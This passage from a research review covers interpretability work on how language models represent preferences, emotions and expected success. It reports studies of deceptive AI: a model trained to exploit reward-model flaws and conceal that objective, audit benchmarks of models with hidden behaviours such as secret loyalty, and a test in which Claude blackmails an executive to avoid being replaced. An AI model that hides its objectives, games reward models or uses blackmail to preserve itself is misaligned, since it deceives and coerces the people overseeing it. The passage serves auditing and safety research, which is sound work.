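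A brain or network might also make choices through processing distributed across the whole system, without separate modules. Balasubramani, Moreno-Bote and Hayden (2018) explored this possibility with a trained network in *Using a Simple Neural Network to Delineate Some Principles*, and reinterpreted earlier recordings of neurons in light of it.

### Language models with a hidden objective

Researchers have also trained language models toward known goals, such as solving a maze described in text or preferring a particular word. In the most elaborate attempt, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model an objective and trained it not to reveal it. The objective involved reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges.

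The researchers first trained the model on made-up documents describing 52 flaws in reward models. One was a tendency to give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these flaws. The model also began to exploit the other five, as well as new ones it read about in the prompt. This suggests that it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, rather than just 47 separate habits.

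Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its training data and succeeded, while the fourth could only talk to it and failed after more than 70 hours. The fastest team needed 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers interpret each feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked at the active features, and found one that responds to text about flaws in reward models, which led the team to the made-up documents.

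Marks and colleagues later found that they could also turn up the documents without looking inside the model, using an ordinary search of the training data for text similar to the same sentence. The feature, which at first seemed to reveal the model's secret knowledge, might only have been responding to the topic of misbehaving AI.

Other results are harder to explain that way. Features about the flaws were also active when the model exploited those flaws, for example by putting chocolate in a recipe, even though the text didn't mention reward models. In ordinary conversations, two such features were active on 96% and 91% of the markers that open the assistant's turn. The model seems to activate its knowledge of reward models almost every time it is about to answer.

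These features represent knowledge related to a goal, but not necessarily the goal itself. A person who works for tips may think about what customers like before every conversation, but so may a researcher who studies tipping. If a feature represented the drive to please reward models, strengthening it should make the model exploit their flaws more. Marks and colleagues found that steering with these features had large effects, but for some flaws the effect was the opposite of what they expected, and they didn't know why. So the features affect the behaviour, but they don't simply control how much the model favours reward models' approval.

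Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a similar model for others to study. Small follow-ups have found traces of the concealment more readily than traces of the objective. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* reports features that are more active when the model hides its behaviour than when it admits to it, though some of them reflect patterns that existed before the deceptive training. *When are concealment features learned* finds that the features linked to deflecting questions appear only after the model has been trained to resist interrogation. It also found no sign, across 2,250 answers, that the model goes along with reward models' preferences more than other evaluators'. The original model did respond more to reward models, so the copy may not have learned the same objective.

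Larger tests have made internal tools look less useful for finding hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country. An automated investigator did best with tools that generate varied questions for the model, and worse with tools that look inside it. Anthropic adds that the internal tools helped mainly with easier models, and that the investigator often failed to draw the right conclusion from accurate evidence. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports similar problems with language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These oracles gave some useful answers on tasks close to their training, but helped little on safety tasks.

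One result does point to concentration. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compared the weights of AuditBench models before and after the training that gave them their hidden behaviour. Keeping only the main direction of change in each weight matrix was enough to isolate the behaviour. This shows that a late, narrow round of training makes a compact change, but it provides little evidence about preferences that a model acquires gradually from varied data. Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues, in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that how easily interpretability tools detect a hidden behaviour depends strongly on how researchers trained it into the model.

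An audit succeeds if it reveals the objective a model is pursuing, so a feature that represents knowledge is enough. Finding a representation of an outcome's value would take an experiment more like the monkeys' juice task. Researchers could measure how much recipe quality the model will give up for a higher score from a reward model, and then look for a signal that rises and falls with that amount.

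## Directions fitted to a language model's choices

### Utilities from forced choices

Researchers don't deliberately give an ordinary language model a goal, but they can use its choices to score outcomes and then look for those scores inside the model. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

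Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers tested only some, mainly those that seemed close in value or included outcomes they had rarely tested. They also presented each pair in both orders. When two outcomes are close in value, some models choose the same letter in both orders. GPT-4o tends to answer "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Averaging over the two orders turns this habit into a 50% preference, and utilities fitted to the averaged answers predict other choices much better. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models use a fixed letter to express indifference. But averaging would also cancel a simple bias towards one letter, so the better fit doesn't show which explanation is right.

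The researchers converted the answers into utilities with a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around an average, μ, with a variance, σ². The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 1.5 and a variance of 0.64, while a cloud storage account has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.36. The averages differ by 1, and the square root of the summed variances is also 1, so their ratio is 1. Since Φ(1) is about 0.84, the language model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time. If both variances were 2, the ratio would fall to 0.5, and Φ(0.5) is about 69%.

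Only differences between the fitted utilities are meaningful, as with the Q values inferred from probabilities. The utilities can show that the model ranks a kayak above a storage account, but not whether it represents either as good.

Utilities described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues checked sets of three outcomes for cyclic preferences and found them in fewer than 1% of sets for the largest models. Choosing at random between each pair would produce cycles in 25% of sets.

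Consistent choices don't require stored utilities, so the researchers also examined the open models' activations. They gave each model one outcome at a time and trained linear probes to predict that outcome's fitted utility from the activations. The probes were more accurate in larger models, and in the largest they were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices.

Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that language models represent utility. However, larger models also represent the content of a text better, which gives a probe more descriptive facts to use. Detecting mentions of death, poverty and leisure could be much of what a probe needs to rank poverty relief above a kayak and a kayak above an asteroid. The probes also scored each outcome with no alternative present, so the scores could not have depended on the other options.

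### How stable the preferences are

The basic result also appears in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven recent models in four domains, including animals and government policies. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, so a model's stated preferences may not reveal what would motivate it.

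Preferences that fit one set of options can also extend badly to others. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. A model that values what an outcome offers should choose a stronger version at least as often as a weaker one against the same alternative. The researchers compared each series of seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives, asking about every pair 20 times.

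When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning first, its preference for the outcome rose or held steady throughout the series in only 41% of cases, compared with 54% for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and 25% for GPT-5.4 Nano. Reasoning before answering raised these figures to 59%, 74% and 58%. GPT-5.4, the largest of the three models, was less coherent than Mini in both conditions, which fits poorly with the earlier finding that coherence grows with scale.

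This test is strict because a whole series fails if a model chooses an outcome in 10 of 20 trials and a stronger version in 9. It also relies on another language model, GPT-5.5, to confirm that each version improves on the last. The test requires finer distinctions than the search for cycles did. Three outcomes drawn at random will often differ greatly in value, as a kayak and an asteroid impact do, so a model with only a rough ranking could avoid cycles and still misorder neighbouring versions of one outcome.

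Rough rankings also change less than precise ones when the setting changes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no writing task. The broad order of the categories stayed the same, but the order within them changed considerably, and the rates at which models traded one good for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

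Such rates were among the most striking results in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They calculated this by fitting a curve to the utility of different amounts of each good:

utility of N units = a × ln(N) + b

If two goods have the same a, one unit of the first is worth exp((b₁ − b₂) / a) units of the second. When a is 0.5, changing the difference between b₁ and b₂ by only 0.45 changes this exchange rate by a factor of about 2.5, though it might barely alter the ranking. A rate of ten to one would become about 25 to one or four to one, depending on the direction of the change. This is a serious weakness in a common currency, which is supposed to fix exchange rates.

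The original paper partly answers this criticism. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into other languages, reworded them, relabelled the options and placed them in long software logs, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely changed. Trhlik and colleagues reply that none of these variations gives the model a different task.

A different job may also change whose preferences the model expresses. A video script is spoken in the first person, so a model writing one might choose what the speaker would. Trhlik and colleagues never told the models to play a character, but they acknowledge that the video script makes the model speak as the user. If the model is switching between characters, its choices could change even if it values options in the same way for each character.

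### A preference vector for tasks

Gilg and colleagues looked for a shared way of valuing options in a language model's choices between pairs of tasks, which are closer to ordinary use than choices between states of the world. The 6,000 tasks included real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They fitted a Thurstonian utility to each task, then trained a linear probe on 4,000 of the tasks to predict that utility from the model's activations. They gave the model one task per message and took the activations at the marker that ends the user's message. They call the probe's direction the preference vector.

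On held-out tasks, the probe's scores correlated with the utilities at 0.867 in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, and at 0.943 in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, from Alibaba. The scores therefore account for about 75% and 89% of the variation in utility. When the researchers left one topic at a time, such as coding or fiction, out of the training data and tested the probe on that topic, the correlations fell only to 0.834 and 0.872. This suggests that the signal generalizes across kinds of task, but the researchers did not use these probes to compare tasks with money or human lives.

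To check whether the probes were only detecting what the tasks were about, Gilg and colleagues trained another probe on a text encoder, a network that turns a passage into numbers summarizing its content. If content were enough, this probe should have predicted the utilities just as well. The probes on both language models predicted them better, by a wider margin on topics left out of their training. This is a strict comparison, because the encoder's summary may also contain some evaluative information that a probe trained on utilities can use.

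A more informative test keeps the task the same and changes what the model likes. When the researchers told a model "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese", its choices of cheese-related tasks shifted, and the probe's scores shifted with them (correlation about 0.95). In a subtler version, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to give the character an interest or an aversion. The task that matched the sentence had the largest change in probe score of 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

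A probe might pass these tests by detecting that the prompt and the task mention the same thing. So the researchers also set preferences against each other, for example by telling the model that it loves cheese but finds maths tedious, then offering it a maths problem about cheese. The probe's scores still correlated with the model's choices (0.88). They reflect how the model weighs considerations against each other, as a total value should. But the probe itself may be adding up considerations that the model represents separately, so this doesn't prove that the total exists inside the model.

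To test whether the preference vector affects Gemma's choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the model's activations for the words of one task and subtracted it from those for the other. They tested 150 pairs of tasks, each in both orders. At a strength of 6% of the activations' typical size, Gemma chose the boosted task about 99% of the time. With the signs reversed, it chose that task about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. The researchers chose the range from −6% to +6% after seeing some of the results, partly because stronger pushes made the answers less coherent.

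Steering only one of the tasks had about half as much effect. When both tasks were harmless, steering one down reliably made the model avoid it, but steering one up made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already rates most harmless tasks highly, which leaves little room to raise them.

Steering worked best at layer 23, whereas the probe's readings were most general at layer 32. By layer 32, the model may already be storing its decision. The researchers copied the activations at the end of one prompt into another prompt with two unrelated tasks. This still switched the model's choice in about 31% of cases, so part of what the model stores there seems to be the position of the winning option, regardless of its value.

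Gemma made the same choice in 98–99% of pairs after the researchers removed the preference vector, even when they removed it at layer 23. Oddly, removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving about 75–96% the same. The vector can therefore control choices that do not depend on it. Gilg and colleagues think the model spreads the calculation over many directions, so it can do without this one. They also allow that removing one direction from activations with 5,376 dimensions may be too small a change to matter.

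Other directions also carry information about preferences. When the researchers removed the preference vector and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe predicted the utilities of new tasks on familiar topics nearly as well as the original, but its accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar topics. So the preference vector is unusual in how widely it applies.

In Qwen, the probe read utilities more accurately than in Gemma but barely steered choices. Pushing a task up rather than down changed how often Qwen chose it by 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, and much stronger pushes did not help. The trial used only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen also sends each word through only some of its components, and steering at a single layer tends to work less well in models with this design. Qwen may still use a value signal when it chooses, but the causal evidence for one comes only from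 Gemma.

The vector may not represent preference alone. It also separates true statements from false ones, and a model might prefer tasks it expects to succeed at.

### The same vector in other personas

Gilg and colleagues wrote prompts for six personas with very different tastes, including a mathematician who loves proofs, a slacker who avoids effort and an evil character who enjoys cruelty. They measured each persona's utilities for the 6,000 tasks and compared them with those of the Assistant, the helpful character that the model plays by default.

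The evil persona's utilities correlate with the Assistant's at −0.146, so each tends slightly to like tasks the other dislikes. If a probe trained on the Assistant only predicted what the Assistant would like, its scores should also correlate with the evil persona's utilities at about −0.146. But when the researchers applied the probe to the model's activations while it played the evil persona, the correlation was +0.243, which means the probe partly tracks what the character making the choice considers good.

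A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. But in all 42 pairings of a training persona with a different test persona, the probe predicted the test persona's utilities better than the training persona's utilities did, and the average correlation was about 0.44.

The researchers also compared harmful and harmless responses they wrote into the model's side of the conversation. In Gemma, the Assistant's probe scored the harmless responses 4.52 points higher on average, but under the evil persona it scored the harmful ones 1.15 points higher. A probe on the text encoder still scored the harmless responses higher for the same conversations. In Qwen, the gap narrowed under the evil persona but did not reverse.

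Steering transferred across personas better than prediction did. The vector fitted to the Assistant moved the six personas' choices from about 5% to 95% on average. It could also make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one. This is evidence that the vector doesn't only make the model follow its persona prompt more closely, since that would have led the evil persona to choose the harmful task.

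A probe trained on one persona transfers only partially to others, and its errors lean towards the preferences of the persona it was trained on. Gilg and colleagues checked whether the errors also leaned towards a set of preferences shared by all personas, as they might if a single underlying agent were playing every persona. They found no such shared preferences. The predictions did not lean especially towards the Assistant's preferences, and they leaned slightly more towards the mathematician's.

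This does not count against a common currency, because people can use the same money and want different things. The personas appear to share part of a scale for valuing tasks. A score can also change with the persona without failing invariance, as long as the persona's choices change too.

Training a character into a model's weights, instead of describing it in a prompt, gave conflicting results. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model beat the comparison of utilities for all 11 characters that other researchers had trained into it. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, probes hardly transferred. The ordinary model's probe correlated with the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and the sadist's probe correlated with the ordinary model's utilities at +0.05.

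The two experiments differ in model, size and training method, so it isn't clear which of these matters. Gilg and colleagues raise the possibility that smaller models represent different personas' preferences with a shared set of directions, while larger ones have enough capacity to represent them separately. Either way, a developer who fits a preference monitor to a model's default character can't assume it will still work after further training changes that character, when the monitor would be most useful.

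### Emotion vectors and preferences

Anthropic's researchers also studied preferences, but they started from directions for emotions, which they found without using the model's choices. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write about 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They then removed patterns that also varied in neutral text and called the resulting direction an emotion vector.

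They then asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and gave each an Elo rating, the score used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings 583. Separately, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the activation of the emotion vectors on the words describing it. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo ratings at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

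To test for a causal effect, the researchers split the activities into two halves and steered only one half. Adding the "blissful" vector to the words describing those activities raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, an activity previously rated equal to another would be chosen over it 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% of the time with "hostile" added.

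Sofroniew and colleagues repeated this with 35 vectors. The more strongly an emotion had correlated with preference, the more steering with it changed preference (r = 0.85). They picked the 35 to include emotions with positive and negative correlations, which may make the relationship look stronger than it would across all 171. They also steered at half the typical size of the activations, compared with 6% in the experiment on Gemma, which makes it less certain that the model's ordinary choices work this way.

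The 171 emotion vectors vary most along a dimension of valence, with emotions such as joy at one end and fear at the other. Positions along this dimension correlate at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The second dimension roughly matches arousal, which separates outrage from serenity. These two dimensions account for 26% and 15% of the variation among the vectors, so most of the variation lies along other dimensions. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this structure surprising, since a simpler analysis of the stories might well produce it too.

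The vectors track the emotion at each point in a text more than a lasting mood. In one conversation, where the model replies calmly to an excited user, the "calm" vector is nearly inactive on the user's words and becomes active on the reply. The model uses largely the same vectors for whoever is speaking, whether the user, the Assistant or a character in a story, and a separate set for the other party to the conversation.

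A transformer can look back at its activations for earlier words, so it has little need to represent a mood continuously. It can retrieve a character's grief when that character speaks again. Sofroniew and colleagues searched for a persistent emotional state by training a classifier on conversations in which characters hid their feelings or talked about something else. The classifier did well on similar conversations, but the passages it picked out in ordinary documents had little emotional content. They caution that a lasting state could still exist in a form that their probes miss.

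One objection is that emotion vectors track the situation in the text, not how the model evaluates it. In an example from Sofroniew and colleagues' paper, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user expressed no fear. They say this reflects the model's assessment of the situation. Recognizing an overdose as dangerous is a kind of evaluation, but it is compatible with any attitude towards the danger, including a poisoner's.

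The objection weakens the evidence from correlations. Defrauding elderly people is hostile, so a hostility vector should activate on a description of it whether or not the model objects to fraud. Steering is better evidence because it shows that the signal can affect what the model chooses. But adding the hostility vector at the words for an activity may make the model read the activity as more hostile, which would give it ordinary reasons to avoid it.

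A test modeled on the persona experiments could distinguish these explanations. If Claude played a character who enjoys cruelty, the fraud would still be hostile, but the character would want to commit it. A vector that tracks the situation should then stay active, while one that tracks the model's evaluation should change with the preference, as the preference vector did in Gemma.

### One direction or many

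A single preference vector and a large set of emotion vectors could both accurately describe the same activations. Suppose every emotion vector has a valence part and an arousal part, such as (0.8, −0.3) for "blissful", (−0.8, 0.4) for "hostile" and (0.1, 0.9) for "surprised", and that choices depend only on valence. A probe fitted to the choices would then find one direction, (1, 0). Adding the "blissful" vector would raise an option's worth by 0.8, adding "hostile" would lower it by 0.8, and adding "surprised" would raise it by only 0.1. Each emotion would affect choices to the extent that its vector overlaps with the preference vector.

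This account predicts the correlation of 0.85 between reading and steering. The model also uses both kinds of vector for more than one character, and both influence its choices when researchers apply them to the words that describe an option. A shared origin in learning to predict what characters will do would explain these similarities. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model's preferences and emotion vectors were much the same before its training as an assistant, though that training reduced its preference for harmful activities.

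For choices between tasks, the two findings seem to describe the same structure rather than conflict. The preference vector summarizes the part of that structure that best predicts choice, and the emotion vectors divide it more finely.

Distinctions finer than valence matter for other behaviour. In one test, Claude plays an AI system that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. The rate rose to 72% when researchers steered the model towards "desperate" and fell to zero when they steered it towards "calm". Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, although the two would have had opposite effects if only valence mattered. A monitor that read only a preference vector could therefore miss the difference between sadness and desperation, even though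 only desperation made blackmail more common.

The case for a single structure is also indirect, because one group studied Gemma and Qwen and the other studied Claude. A more convincing test would fit both kinds of vector in one model, remove the preference vector from each emotion vector, and steer with what remains. If steering no longer changed the model's choices between tasks, the emotion vectors must have been working through the preference vector. If it still did, they would also affect choices in other ways, which is plausible, since removing Gemma's preference vector changed its choices little.

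## Signals of expected success inside language models

### Temporal-difference error

A preference vector scores the tasks a model could take on. Once the model has begun a task, it would also be useful to have an estimate of how likely its current approach is to succeed. This estimate is a value function in the reinforcement learning sense, and it can be high even for a task that the preference vector scores low.

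Suppose a model earns 1 for solving a maths problem and 0 for failing. After reading the problem, it has a 0.5 chance of success. It finds a good method, which raises the chance to 0.8, then makes a slip that lowers it to 0.3. It corrects the slip and gets the right answer. The temporal-difference error at each step is the new estimate minus the previous one, and at the end the actual reward takes the place of the new estimate:

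- finding the method: 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3
- making the slip: 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5
- getting the right answer: 1 − 0.3 = +0.7

The errors add up to 0.5, the reward minus the first estimate, so they divide the overall surprise among the steps that caused it. The full formula multiplies each new estimate by a discount factor just below 1, so distant rewards count slightly less. A learner can use the errors to see which steps helped and to improve its estimates by moving each one towards the next.

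Some dopamine neurons behave as if they compute these errors. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which monkeys received juice after a light came on. At first the neurons fired more when the juice arrived. After training, they fired when the light came on instead, and their activity dipped if no juice followed. If the juice is worth 1, the light raises the estimate from 0 to 1, an error of +1. Juice that arrives as expected causes no error, and missing juice causes one of −1. The same juice can produce a strong response or none, depending on whether the monkey expected it, even if the monkey likes it equally each time.

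Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) reported temporal difference learning in Llama 3 70B when the model had to solve reinforcement-learning problems from its prompt (*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*).

### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Xu and colleagues searched several open models for signals of both the chance of success and the temporal-difference error. They call each position in a layer's list of activations a neuron. They call neurons that predict the chance of success value neurons, and those that predict the errors dopamine neurons. They borrow these names from neuroscience without claiming any biological correspondence.

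To find value neurons, Xu and colleagues trained a probe to estimate the chance of a correct answer from one layer's activations. The probe is a small two-layer network, so it can detect more complicated patterns than a linear probe can. Training minimizes its temporal-difference errors, which pulls each estimate towards the next one and the last estimate towards the actual result. They chose this method because a probe trained to predict the result directly could rely on fixed features of the question.

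They then ranked the neurons by the total size of the probe's weights on each one and discarded the lowest-ranked ones. They tested how well the remaining neurons predicted success by taking the probe's estimate after the model had read a question but before it wrote anything. They scored these estimates by AUC, the chance that a question the model goes on to answer correctly gets a higher estimate than one it gets wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. The AUC hardly changed even when they discarded 99% of the neurons, leaving a few dozen in a layer of several thousand. They found the same pattern on tests of maths, science, coding and following instructions.

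Fewer than 1% of the neurons are enough to make the prediction, but others may carry the same information.

The probe predicted success only modestly well, with an AUC that averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, even with the best level of pruning in each case. Asking the models how confident they were gave an AUC of 0.52, while question length alone gave 0.62 and beat the probe on both benchmarks in the smallest model. Much of the signal at this stage may be how hard the question looks, which bears on the chance of success but requires no assessment of the model's own progress. At the end of the answer, when the probe can use the model's reasoning, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

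Finding dopamine neurons was harder because the researchers had to measure how much each paragraph of an answer changed the chance of success. They had the model finish the answer several times from the end of each paragraph and counted how often it was right. They then trained a second probe to predict the change from one paragraph to the next, using only paragraphs that shifted the chance by more than 0.3. A small share of neurons was again enough for the prediction. One of them became more active when the model found a crucial step and less active when it made a logical error.

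These examples show a clearer pattern than the overall result. In one model, the correlation between predicted and actual changes averaged 0.28 across layers. Even so, the probe helped guide a search. When the model wrote four candidates for each paragraph and the probe picked one, accuracy on the maths benchmark MATH500 averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% when picking at random and 67.3% when using the model's own estimate that a candidate was correct.

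### Removing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons to zero, one layer at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers. Accuracy was 74.6% when they zeroed the same number of random neurons, and 76.4% when they zeroed neurons that the same procedure had picked out for predicting the next word.

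The damage also depended on the task. These are the results for removing value neurons in layer 2:

| Benchmark | Type of question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, although it looks like strong support for the idea that reasoning depends on an internal estimate of success. They mainly worry that the value neurons may overlap with a few positions where activations are unusually large. A network can rely on such positions for all kinds of processing, so setting them to zero could break the model even if they have nothing to do with reward.

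Xu and colleagues partly checked for this in layer 2. Removing what other researchers call massive activations left accuracy on MATH500 at 76.0%. Removing "rogue dimensions", a few positions that dominate comparisons between activations, lowered it by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. The best-known outsized activations therefore don't account for most of the damage in that layer. But the checks didn't cover layer 5, where removing the value neurons caused the largest drop, to 1.2%. They also don't know whether probes trained on a different set of answers would select the same neurons.

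The size of the drop is a reason for doubt. A student who can't tell how well an exam is going can still add fractions. Losing an estimate of success might stop a model from catching its mistakes, but a model that gets almost everything wrong has probably lost something more basic.

The contrast with factual recall also doesn't show that the neurons are specific to reward, because answers that need reasoning are usually longer. If the damage gave each step of an answer a 1% chance of going wrong, a 5-step answer would be right about 95% of the time, but a 100-step answer would be right only about 37% of the time.

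The value neurons seem to exist before reinforcement learning. About 44% of the value neurons in the original Qwen model were also value neurons in a version trained by reinforcement learning, compared with about 1% expected by chance. This overlap fits the idea that learning to predict text already produces an estimate of success. It also fits the possibility that the value neurons are just neurons with unusually large activations, which further training would probably leave in the same positions.

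Another experiment suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model's estimate of expected success much stronger. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction that separates good from bad outcomes in a text-based maze. In a small Qwen model, this direction contributed about 3% of the explained variation in future reward, beyond what facts such as the model's position and progress revealed. After reinforcement learning in the maze, a direction fitted in the same way contributed about 38%. A signal for good and bad events may turn into a forecast of reward only when training makes forecasting useful, as one would expect if reinforcement learning builds something like Byrnes's critic.

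### The value axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used a guessing game to look for a signal of expected success. A player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as mentioning a type of bird, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Once the player discovers the rule, it gets every new paragraph right on the first try. Under the bird rule, it might turn "I ate a sandwich in the park" into "I ate a sandwich while a robin watched me from the fence".

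Once the word "robin" appears, the attempt will earn +1. Jiang and colleagues averaged the activations on the words after that point and subtracted the average on the words before it. They call the resulting direction the value axis. Qwen3-8B, the model they studied, only read these games. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 300, playing the part of Qwen, so the researchers could control when the player discovered the rule.

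The axis also worked for 25 rules not used to construct it, separating the words before the crucial point from those after it with an AUC above 0.95 in layers 21 and 22. But the words after that point always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked position could also do well on this test. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have captured features specific to the game, which makes the tests outside the game more important.

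In one of those tests, Qwen answered 455 competition maths problems, and the researchers asked it many times whether each answer was correct. Readings taken just before it replied separated the answers it usually endorsed from those it usually doubted, with an AUC above 0.75. When the researchers wrote the reply themselves, readings were higher for "yes" than for "no". This pattern reversed when they asked whether the answer was incorrect, so the axis doesn't just track agreement. Readings were also lower in answers where the model backtracked, using phrases such as "Wait" or "Actually", and they fell sharply just before it backtracked.

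Steering had matching effects. Pushing Qwen's activations up along the axis made it more likely to say that a partial answer would turn out correct, and less likely to backtrack. Pushing them down did the opposite. On programming problems, pushing up produced shorter solutions with fewer comments, while pushing down produced long explanations of the code. Jiang and colleagues note that the functional welfare axis, a direction that other researchers found by training a model with rewards and punishments, has similar effects on backtracking and stated confidence.

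These experiments mostly concern whether the model expects to be right, which can differ from whether it is right. The researchers came closer to testing actual success when they took correct solutions to 225 programming problems and compared them with damaged versions. Readings were higher on the correct code, but bugs lowered them less reliably than replacing variable names with single letters, which makes code harder to read without breaking it. The axis may therefore partly track how orderly or familiar the code looks.

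The signal does respond to training on a particular kind of problem. After Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen on school maths problems, readings rose on correct answers to new problems of that kind, but not on answers to harder competition problems. The rise could reflect growing confidence or, again, familiarity.

### Confidence in larger models

Most of these results come from one fairly small model, but the link between confidence and backtracking also appears in larger ones. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three models with 32 billion parameters in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. The models proposed only one distinct answer in about 87% of responses, but averaged about eight proposals per response before stopping.

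At each proposal, the researchers had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and fitted a direction that separated high ratings from low ones. Adding this direction made the model less likely to continue with a word such as "Wait". It worked about as well as a direction fitted to separate proposals where the model stopped from those where it went on. Adding the confidence direction throughout the rest of a response shortened the response by about 1,300 tokens (words or word fragments) on average, while subtracting it added about 2,500. Neither change reduced accuracy much.

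Pushing the models along the stopping direction had little effect on their stated confidence. In Olmo 3, switching from a downward to an upward push along this direction raised the stated rating by only 1.1 points, compared with 4.7 points for the same switch along the confidence direction. This makes sense if confidence is one of several reasons to stop, just as students may hand in an exam because they are sure of their answers or because they have run out of time. The stopping direction could then reflect something other than confidence. Indeed, stated confidence correlated only weakly with stopping within a response (0.22, out of a possible maximum of 0.57).

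### Training a preference for a word

Jiang and colleagues also tested what happens to the value axis when training changes a model's preferences. They used direct preference optimization, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. They trained 50 copies of Qwen, each to pick a different word, such as "accordion", whenever it appeared in a short list. On average, the copies picked their word 88% of the time, up from 27%.

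The researchers then wrote each word in a list into the model's side of the conversation, as if the model had chosen it, and read the value axis on that word. The preferred word ranked highest in 36.2% of trials, up from a near-chance 21%. The reading also rose when the preferred word appeared in an ordinary sentence in the model's reply, by about 25 times as much as for other words.

This change spread to unrelated work. When the researchers told a model to use its preferred word in function and variable names, it wrote shorter code with fewer comments. Other words had no such effect, and words that models had learned to avoid led to longer code with more comments. Jiang and colleagues conclude that using a rewarded word made the models more confident in their code. A simpler explanation may be that training linked the preferred word with brief replies, since the reply in their example of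 the word-picking task is a single word.

Another test counts against the idea that the axis measures how much a model likes something, which the training experiment alone could suggest. In ten of the trained models, the researchers read the axis on the same words in the user's message, where the model saw its options but hadn't yet picked one. The preferred word ranked highest there in 19.3% of trials before training and 20.2% after. In the same models' replies, the figure rose from 24.1% to 35.9%.

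Jiang and colleagues also steered an option in the user's message along the axis, using the original Qwen. Qwen chose the option most often, about 38% of the time, when the push was close to zero, and less often when the push was strong in either direction. If the axis measured desirability, pushing the option up should have made Qwen choose it more often. They conclude that the axis tracks the model's confidence in the course it has taken, not how desirable an option is.

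### Expected success and desirability

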